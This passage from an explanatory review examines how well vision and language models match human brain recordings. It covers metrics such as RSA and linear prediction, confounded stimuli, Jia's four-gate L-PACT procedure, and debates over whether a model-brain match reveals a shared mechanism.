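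One study compared 47 vision models with fMRI recordings of ten people watching about 1,100 three-second videos. In most brain areas, several models did about as well as the best one, despite differences in architecture, training data and objective. The brain's patterns were consistent from person to person and distinct for each area. In six areas, these patterns also resembled the pattern of physical connections in a separate sample of 1,065 people more than expected by chance.

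No model matched the brain-to-brain patterns. The V-JEPA 2 family of video models had the highest average scores under both RSA and linear prediction, but its patterns were unlike those of most brain areas. Requiring models to both score well and match the brain-to-brain pattern ruled out this family for most areas and left far fewer candidates overall.

Höfling and colleagues' study also shows how much a claim of success can depend on the metric. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a model should count as brain-like only if its internal activity is as close to a person's as another person's is. The best models in the study reached or exceeded that standard in almost all areas with linear prediction, but showed no sign of having reached it with RSA.

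Even the result for linear prediction depends on which human benchmark the model is compared with. One person's recordings are noisy and so predict other people's poorly, whereas a model's activations have no measurement noise. The benchmark was substantially higher when the average of nine people's recordings was used to predict the tenth's.

A layer that contains all of V1's features fails the alignment-pattern test if it also contains the features of later areas. A good pattern is therefore evidence that a layer is specific to an area, but a bad one doesn't show that the layer lacks the area's features. The method could be applied to the language network and the areas around it, but many language recordings have low reliability, which would make the patterns harder to estimate.

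### Confounded stimuli

RSA can also give a high score to two systems that represent different features, if those features vary together in the stimuli. Collecting more data from the same stimuli doesn't fix this. For example, a brain area might respond only to a sentence's topic, while a model represents only its length. Suppose the test set has two sentences about animals, with 5 and 6 words, and two about finance, with 15 and 16 words. In the brain area, the distances are 0 within a topic and 1 between topics. In the model, they are 1 within a topic and 9 to 11 between topics. The correlation between the two sets of distances is 0.99.

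Changing only the stimuli, so that each topic has one short and one long sentence, removes the match. If the animal sentences have 5 and 15 words and the finance sentences 6 and 16, the correlation drops to −0.50.

*Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* shows the same effect with image classifiers. Two systems that classify objects in qualitatively different ways can easily get a high RSA score when the images contain such confounds. The paper argues that past vision datasets probably contain them, which could explain why networks with high scores fail to reproduce the results of most psychological experiments on vision. It recommends changing the images so that the confounded properties vary separately.

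Regression can also mislead when properties of the sentences vary together. In the first set of four sentences, length predicts the brain's response to topic almost perfectly. Hadidi and colleagues found a real case of this problem, in which position and word rate account for much of GPT-2 XL's brain score. The problem is hard to avoid with natural stories, because researchers can't vary one property while holding the others constant. With sentences written for the purpose, like those of Fodor and colleagues, researchers can at least choose which properties vary together.

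### Four gates for language models

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, combined several of these tests for language models in a procedure named L-PACT. It draws mainly on three sets of recordings: Brain Treebank (10 people with electrodes in the brain), Podcast ECoG (9 people) and MEG-MASC (11 people). The six models range from DistilGPT-2 to Qwen3-1.7B. A model has to pass four gates:

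1. **Prediction.** It must predict brain activity better than simple baseline features and better than every severe control.
2. **Relations.** Its pattern of scores across brain sites must resemble a brain-to-brain pattern more than the controls' patterns do.
3. **Mechanism.** Removing one kind of information from its features, such as surprisal or the boundaries between phrases, must harm predictions of the matching brain responses more than predictions of others.
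4. **Reliability.** Its match must reach a set fraction of the match between brain recordings.

The severe controls are altered or artificial versions of the model's features. One control shifts the real features in time, so that they no longer line up with the recording. Another consists of random features that change as slowly as the real ones. Others shuffle the words, permute the labels of the layers or cut off the earlier context. The calculation for the first gate is:

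Δ = s_model − max(s_baseline, s_control 1, s_control 2, …)

Suppose a model scores 0.08, the baseline scores 0.03, and three controls score 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09. The model is 0.05 above the baseline but 0.01 below the best control, so it fails.

Jia applied the procedure to 146 cases, each a combination of factors such as the model, the dataset and the kind of information. None passed any gate. Looser criteria would have produced many apparent successes:

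| Looser criterion | Comparisons that met it | Comparisons that passed the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts better than the baseline | 196 of 414 | 0 |
| Pattern similarity above zero | 1,224 of 2,304 | 0 |
| Predicts worse after removal of information | 2,710 of 4,320 | 0 |
| At least 25% of the brain-to-brain ceiling | 809 of 2,304 | 0 |

This is a useful warning about the looser criteria. It is also evidence against a match between language models and brains, but only if the procedure could have found one.

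Jia first tested the four gates on artificial data with a planted signal. The data passed all four, but the signal was extremely strong, with a prediction score of 0.99. This shows that a strong signal can pass, but not that the weak effects typical of brain recordings would. In a more realistic check, Jia treated one brain recording as the "model" for another and tested whether its pattern across sites matched better than a shuffled pattern. All nine summary measures passed for Brain Treebank, which allowed a comparison of repeated runs, but none passed for Podcast ECoG, which allowed only a comparison of different people.

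The podcast result matters because a language model is presumably less like a person's brain than another person's brain is. If another brain fails the test, we can conclude very little from a model's failure. Jia also ran the relational test of the language models only on MEG-MASC, and didn't run the brain-to-brain version on that dataset. The brain recordings only had to do better than a shuffled order of sites, which is an easier standard than the one for the models.

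The prediction results have similar problems. In the analysis for the third gate, the models' average scores before any removal were 0.021 for Brain Treebank, −0.0001 for MEG-MASC and −0.014 for Podcast ECoG, so there was almost no match for the controls to explain. In the podcast data, the basic checks for responses to word timing failed in all 180 cases, although most of the readable recordings tracked the sound's loudness better than time-shifted controls did. An analysis that can't detect that a person heard a word is unlikely to detect what a language model has in common with that person's brain. Goldstein and colleagues found clear brain scores in their podcast recordings, so the method can work with this kind of data.

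Comparing the model with the best of many controls also makes the first gate hard to pass. Every score contains some noise, so a model that is slightly better than eight controls will often score below whichever one happened to do best. In MEG-MASC, the best control scored 0.244 higher than the model on average, and Jia reports that this control was typically the time-shifted features. Features at the wrong time shouldn't predict brain activity much better than the same features at the right time, so chance probably had a large effect on these scores. When Jia used the average of the three best controls instead, 25 of 414 comparisons passed on prediction and 435 of 2,304 on relations, but no case passed all four gates.

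Some controls also preserve much of what a model could share with a brain. Shuffling the words keeps their meanings, which seem to account for much of the match in ordinary text. Permuting the layers still uses real activations from the same model, and neighbouring layers often match the brain about equally well. A model that scores no higher than these controls may still match the brain, even if the match isn't specific to word order or layer.

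There is less evidence than the number of comparisons suggests. After the eligibility checks, each average for the language models rests on a single independent unit of recording per dataset. The confidence interval for the −0.244 in MEG-MASC therefore runs from −0.244 to −0.244, which Jia acknowledges reflects limited coverage, not precision. The four gates also aren't independent of each other. All 4,320 comparisons for the third gate failed automatically because no model had passed the first.

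The failure of all 146 cases is weak evidence against convergence. Jia doesn't conclude that language models and brains are unrelated, and accepts that larger models or better recordings might pass. The controls are still worth adopting, particularly the time-shifted and slowly changing features, which target the autocorrelation that inflated earlier results.

### The case for linear prediction

One reason to use linear regression as the metric is that a neuron roughly computes a weighted sum of its inputs, as a regression does. If a weighted sum of a model's activations reproduces a brain response, then a neuron connected to those activations could in principle produce it too. Regression is also unaffected by some differences that need not matter to such a neuron, like the factor of ten in the first toy example.

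Supporters of the argument don't always mention that, taken strictly, it supports reverse prediction (predicting the model from the brain) at least as much as the usual brain score, which predicts the brain from the model. Real downstream neurons read the activity of other neurons, so they can extract whatever a regression can predict from that activity. The argument also fits electrode recordings better than fMRI, because no single neuron produces the activity of a voxel.

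Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, offer a mathematical defence. They prove that for two networks that solve a sufficiently hard task with no more units than they need, a linear match in two adjacent layers forces the individual units to match as well. The nonlinear function between the layers is what makes this work. Suppose one network has units *a* and *b*, and the other has *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Each pair is a linear function of the other, so a regression finds a perfect match. Now both networks apply the common function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

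| *a* | *b* | First network after the function | *a* + *b* after the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | (1, 0) | 0 |

The first network has the same values in the second and fourth rows, but the last column is 1 in one of those rows and 0 in the other. No regression can map the same input to two different outputs, so the linear match fails in the next layer. It holds only if the units of the two networks correspond one to one, apart from their scale.

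The theorem also sets a minimum number of units that must match. If the task requires 80 of a layer's 100 units, at least 80% of them have a counterpart in the other network. A second result is that, for such networks, a linear match in the last layer implies a linear match in every earlier layer. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that the choice of metric matters little for hard tasks and that convergence between brains and artificial networks is "probably inevitable".

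It is unclear how far the theorem applies to language models. They probably have many more units than their task requires, which reduces the share of units the guarantee covers. If the task required only 100 of 1,000 units, the guarantee would cover 10% of them. The exact theorem also assumes a perfect linear match, while real brain scores leave most of the activity unexplained (Yamins and Nayebi do prove versions for approximate matches). Most importantly, the theorem assumes that both networks solve the same task. The convergence debate is partly about whether listening to a story and predicting web text are the same task, so the theorem can't settle it.

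They also reply to the objection that a model matches the brain merely because it has many features. In vision, early layers match early brain areas and later layers match later ones, which having many features wouldn't explain. This reply is weaker for language, where Yang and colleagues found no simple progression of layers across brain areas.

Other work suggests that the problem is the flexibility of the regression, not prediction itself. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) limits the mapping to what is needed to translate one animal's brain responses into another's. This mapping aligns the same area strongly across subjects and still separates different areas, so researchers don't have to choose between predicting brain activity well and telling brain areas apart.

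Some results hold under more than one metric. V-JEPA 2 came first under both linear prediction and RSA. More capable language models still tended to match vision models more closely under Gröger and colleagues' nearest-neighbour measure, though this trend weakened considerably under CKA. But agreement between metrics is reassuring only if they have different weaknesses, and slow drift in the recordings can raise both regression and RSA scores.

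| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Linear prediction of the brain | Information in the model that a weighted sum can turn into the brain response | Extra features in the model; differences in the prominence of shared features |
| RSA | Whether the same differences between stimuli are prominent in both systems | Shared information that has little effect on distances; false matches from confounded stimuli |
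| Reverse prediction | Model features that the recorded activity doesn't contain | Features in unrecorded neurons; gains that come only from simplifying the model |
| Alignment patterns | Whether a match is specific to one brain area | An area's features in a layer that also contains many others |
| Severe controls | Scores that timing, slow drift or the number of features could produce | Weak but real matches; matches that the controls share |

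## What a match shows about mechanism

A model can match brain activity under every control without showing how the brain produces that activity. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists disagree about whether models that predict brain responses will help explain how brains work. For language, a 2026 exchange between Samuel Nastase's group and Elliot Murphy sets out the main points of disagreement.

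### Two shared principles

Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, attribute the success of language models to two principles that they also find in brains:

- **Distributed codes.** A pattern of activity across many units represents each word in its context, and each unit responds to a mixture of features. Grammar and meaning correspond to directions and distances in one shared space.
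- **Statistical learning from context.** A model learns the patterns people use without extracting rules for them. English speakers say "he drove her crazy" but not "he drove her sad", and a model picks up this restriction in the same way as it picks up regular past tenses.

The comparison between language models and brains draws on several kinds of recording. Single neurons in language areas respond to mixtures of linguistic features and are sensitive to context. Sentence structure and meaning affect the same areas across the language network. In recordings of about 100 hours of conversation, activations from the speech-recognition model Whisper predicted activity at many electrodes far better than phonemes or parts of speech did. Language models also learn grammar without having it built in, so perhaps brains don't need it built in either.

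Nastase and colleagues state that an encoding model alone can't show that the brain uses an architecture or algorithm similar to the model's. They list differences in circuits, learning rule, objective and training data. A transformer also has exact access to thousands of earlier tokens, whereas people have to condense what they hear as they go. They say they are defending the claim that both systems converged on a similar *format*, the distributed code.

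The claim that brains and language models both use distributed codes is plausible but modest. Its proponents themselves describe such codes as nearly ubiquitous in the brain, including in vision and movement. Artificial networks trained on images or proteins use them too, so finding them in both brains and language models reveals little about how either processes language.

In their bolder conclusion, they attribute the success of language models to "the same computational principles that govern biological brains" and call the result a "fully mechanistic model". Murphy objects to this inference from matching representations to shared principles. "Fully mechanistic" could simply mean that researchers can inspect every step a language model takes, whether or not a brain takes the same steps. The claim of shared principles is harder to defend, because objectives and learning rules are computational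 principles too, and Nastase and colleagues count them among the differences between models and brains.

### Logical, causal and computational gaps

Murphy accepts much of the case, including the argument against assigning each language function to its own area of the cortex. But he objects that a match underdetermines the mechanism, meaning that more than one explanation fits it. He distinguishes logical, causal and computational forms of this problem.

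The **logical** problem is the form of the inference. Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin drew attention to it in 2023 in a paper on comparisons between brains and neural networks. The argument runs:

1. If a model and a brain share a mechanism, the model's activations will predict brain activity.
2. The model's activations predict brain activity.
3. Therefore the model and the brain share a mechanism.

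A language model's ability to predict brain activity doesn't show that it shares the brain's mechanism, because something else could explain the match. In Hadidi and colleagues' reanalysis, a baseline that contained only position and word rate predicted the story recordings better than language models did. That result isn't evidence that the brain understands stories by counting words.

If a shared mechanism guarantees a match, then finding no match shows that the mechanism isn't shared. But that guarantee is rarely safe to assume in practice, because noisy recordings or an unsuitable metric can hide a match between two systems that work in the same way.

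A match doesn't show that the matching information plays a causal role, because a system can contain information without using it. Nastase and colleagues warn that recovering something like a grammatical tree from a language model's attention heads doesn't show that the heads compute with trees. Likewise, when a regression finds a model's features in a brain area, that doesn't show the area uses them. The model may not rely much on the matching heads either. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, the heads that best matched brain recordings were not the ones that contributed most to the model's answers.

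Even if the brain and a language model use the same information, they may compute it with different algorithms. To choose "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", a recurrent network can carry the information that the subject is plural forward in its hidden state. A transformer can look back at its stored vector for "keys". Both then represent "plural" at the word "cabinet", so detecting this with an encoding model doesn't show which method produced it.

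*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* discusses Resnik's doubts about shared algorithms, which rest on a similar difficulty. Researchers still have to connect the shared behaviour to a biologically plausible account of real-time processing. Resnik imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything ever written, and whose brains we can probe. Their fluency would prove that text is enough to learn a language from, but we would still have to find out whether they process a sentence as we do.

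### How much a match should count

Invalid as a proof, the argument can still work as evidence. In Bayesian terms, a match changes the odds that two systems share a mechanism as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(match | shared) / P(match | not shared)

The important number is the probability that systems with *different* mechanisms also match. Suppose someone starts 20% confident that a mechanism is shared, and that a shared mechanism would produce a good match 90% of the time. The table uses invented rates to show how much the match should change that person's mind.

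| How often unlike systems match | Odds multiplied by | Confidence after the match |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 10 | 71% |
| 45% | 2 | 33% |
| 90% | 1 | 20% |

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured a related error rate in a setting where the right answer was known. They started with 20 vision models and 4.5 million human judgements about which object in a group was the odd one out. Their test had four steps:

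1. They fitted a linear transformation to each model's representations so that the model predicted the human choices, and matched its randomness to that of people.
2. They let one model generate artificial choices, as if it were the human participant.
3. They fitted all 20 models to those artificial choices.
4. They checked whether the model that had generated the choices also predicted them best, then repeated the process with each of the other models as the generator.

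With more data, the best-fitting model was more often the right one, but the success rate levelled off below 80%, even with millions of artificial choices. Avitan and Golan trace the mistakes mainly to the linear transformation, which can reshape a wrong model's representations until they fit. The number of effective dimensions left after the transformation also mattered.

A success rate near 80% is still far better than the 5% expected from guessing among 20 models. If the errors were spread evenly, each wrong model would win only about 1% of the time (20% ÷ 19). A win would then multiply the odds that a model was the source by about 76.

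However, the study always included the true source among the candidates. When researchers compare language models with a brain, none of the models may work like the brain, but one will still score highest, so ranking first is not evidence that any of them has the right mechanism. The study also used judgements about objects, so the exact rate may not apply to brain recordings of language.

Models that work differently from the brain often seem to get good brain scores. GPT-2, BERT and recurrent networks often have similar scores, but they combine words in different ways, so the brain can't work like all of them. A good score should therefore be only weak evidence for any claim about a specific algorithm.

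Nastase and colleagues' broader claim is better supported, because all these networks use distributed codes and the main alternative is a system of explicit symbols. The low scores of phonemes and parts of speech are evidence against that alternative. But a short list of categories contains much less information than hundreds of activations, so it could score lower whatever format the brain uses. When Fodor and colleagues tested sentences with swapped roles, a hybrid model with explicit role labels fitted the brain recordings better than transformers did. The recordings therefore don't rule out something like symbolic structure in the brain.

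### Sentences that drive or suppress the language network

Interventions can provide stronger evidence than correlations because researchers change something and see whether the predicted effect follows. For example, they can use a model to choose what people read.

In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) fitted an encoding model based on GPT activations to fMRI responses to 1,000 varied sentences. They then used the model to find new sentences that should produce especially strong or weak responses in the language network. When new participants read these sentences, their responses were stronger or weaker as predicted.

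This is a much harder test than predicting held-out parts of the same recording. The predictions were made before the measurements and for people who weren't in the original scans, so slow drift in those scans can't explain the success. The sentences were also chosen to be extreme, and a regression that had only fit accidental patterns in the first 1,000 sentences would probably have failed on them.

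But the intervention changed the input to the brain, not the brain's mechanism. The result shows that the model captures which properties of a sentence affect the strength of the brain's response. Tuckute and colleagues found that two of the most important were surprisal and how well formed the sentence was. A program that calculated only those two properties might choose many of the same sentences without resembling a brain in any other way.

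Overall response strength is also a single number per sentence, and very different systems can produce similar values. Researchers could learn more about mechanism by choosing sentences for which two rival models make opposite predictions. Nastase and colleagues say that more specific claims require experiments designed to distinguish between competing models.

### Models trained to match the brain less

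The other approach is to change the model. Toneva (2026) argues in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* that although AI systems weren't built to explain the brain, researchers can learn from them by disturbing them, as biologists do with laboratory animals. Merlin and Toneva did this in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, published in March 2026. They deliberately lowered models' brain scores and measured what else the models lost.

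They used BERT, GPT-2 small and a Llama model with one billion parameters. The fMRI recordings came from the eight *Harry Potter* readers in their earlier study and from six people reading 11 stories. Each model had two outputs during the extra training, one that predicted words and one that predicted the recordings. The combined loss was:

L = 0.1 × L_language + 10 × L_brain

The brain output learned to minimise L_brain, the average of −r², where r is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity. Gradient reversal flipped the sign of the training signal before it reached the rest of the model, which therefore learned to make the brain output's predictions worse. Squaring r stops the model from succeeding by turning a correlation of 0.3 into −0.3, which would be just as informative.

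As a control, Merlin and Toneva trained other copies in the same way but shuffled the order of the brain scans, so the scans no longer corresponded to the text. They compared two models only if one had a significantly lower brain score than the other and the two didn't differ significantly at predicting words. For BERT and *Harry Potter*, models for six of the eight participants met these conditions.

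They then used more than 200 datasets to test what linguistic information the models' representations contained. For each dataset, they trained a classifier to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the representations. The models with reduced brain scores did significantly worse overall. They also did worse on average in each of five areas (syntax, meaning, word forms, discourse and reasoning), but none of these differences was significant by itself.

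The effect was clearer for BERT and Llama than for GPT-2. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance with *Harry Potter* (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent with the other stories. The training had lowered GPT-2's brain scores less with those stories than with *Harry Potter*.

Merlin and Toneva conclude that a match with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence, but their control doesn't support so strong a claim. Brain recordings of reading reflect word meaning and grammar, so removing whatever predicts the recordings will also remove some of that information. Shuffled scans give the model no consistent information to remove, so the control models may have done better because they lost less. A closer control would remove an equal amount of linguistic information that does not help predict the recordings.

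The experiment goes beyond correlation in one respect, by indicating that the information a brain score depends on overlaps with information useful for many language tasks. This fits Antonello and Huth's argument about general features. It doesn't show that a model has to process that information the way a brain does.

The models that matched the brain less, however, predicted held-out text from the same stories about as well as the controls. Next-token prediction therefore may not require a high brain score, at least in a model that has already learned the language. But the absence of a significant difference doesn't prove that the models predicted equally well. Merlin and Toneva also measured the brain score only at the last layer, so the middle layers, where language models usually fit brain data best, could have kept much of their match.

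Merlin and Toneva also trained models to match the recordings *more* closely. These models did better on the language tests than the shuffled controls in every setting, but they didn't always beat the original models, so some of their advantage over the controls may reflect damage caused by the control training. *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning* (2026) reports larger gains, of up to 13 percentage points in accuracy, from using brain signals to guide reasoning. Brain signals can be useful for training even if the model and the brain work differently.

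### Testing rival mechanisms

To test for a shared mechanism, researchers would have to disturb corresponding steps in both systems and see whether they fail in the same way. Ablation already makes such disturbances possible in models. In "The keys to the cabinet", researchers could stop a transformer from attending to "keys" after it has processed that word. If it then predicted "is" instead of "are", it had been relying on the vector stored at "keys" and not on a record carried forward from word to word. Researchers cannot block one earlier word in a person's memory as precisely, so it is much harder to find out which method the brain uses.

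Knowing a brain's wiring would help identify its mechanisms, but might not be enough. *FlyHack* (2026) tested a model of fly vision whose connections follow the fly's wiring diagram. The circuits that preserved the model's performance still differed between trained versions and depended on how the researcher described the circuit. The paper concludes that the wiring makes rival explanations specific enough to compare through interventions, but does not single one out. Language models are not constrained by a brain's wiring at all. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) accordingly recommends treating a mechanism found in a model as a hypothesis about the natural system, to be tested separately in that system.
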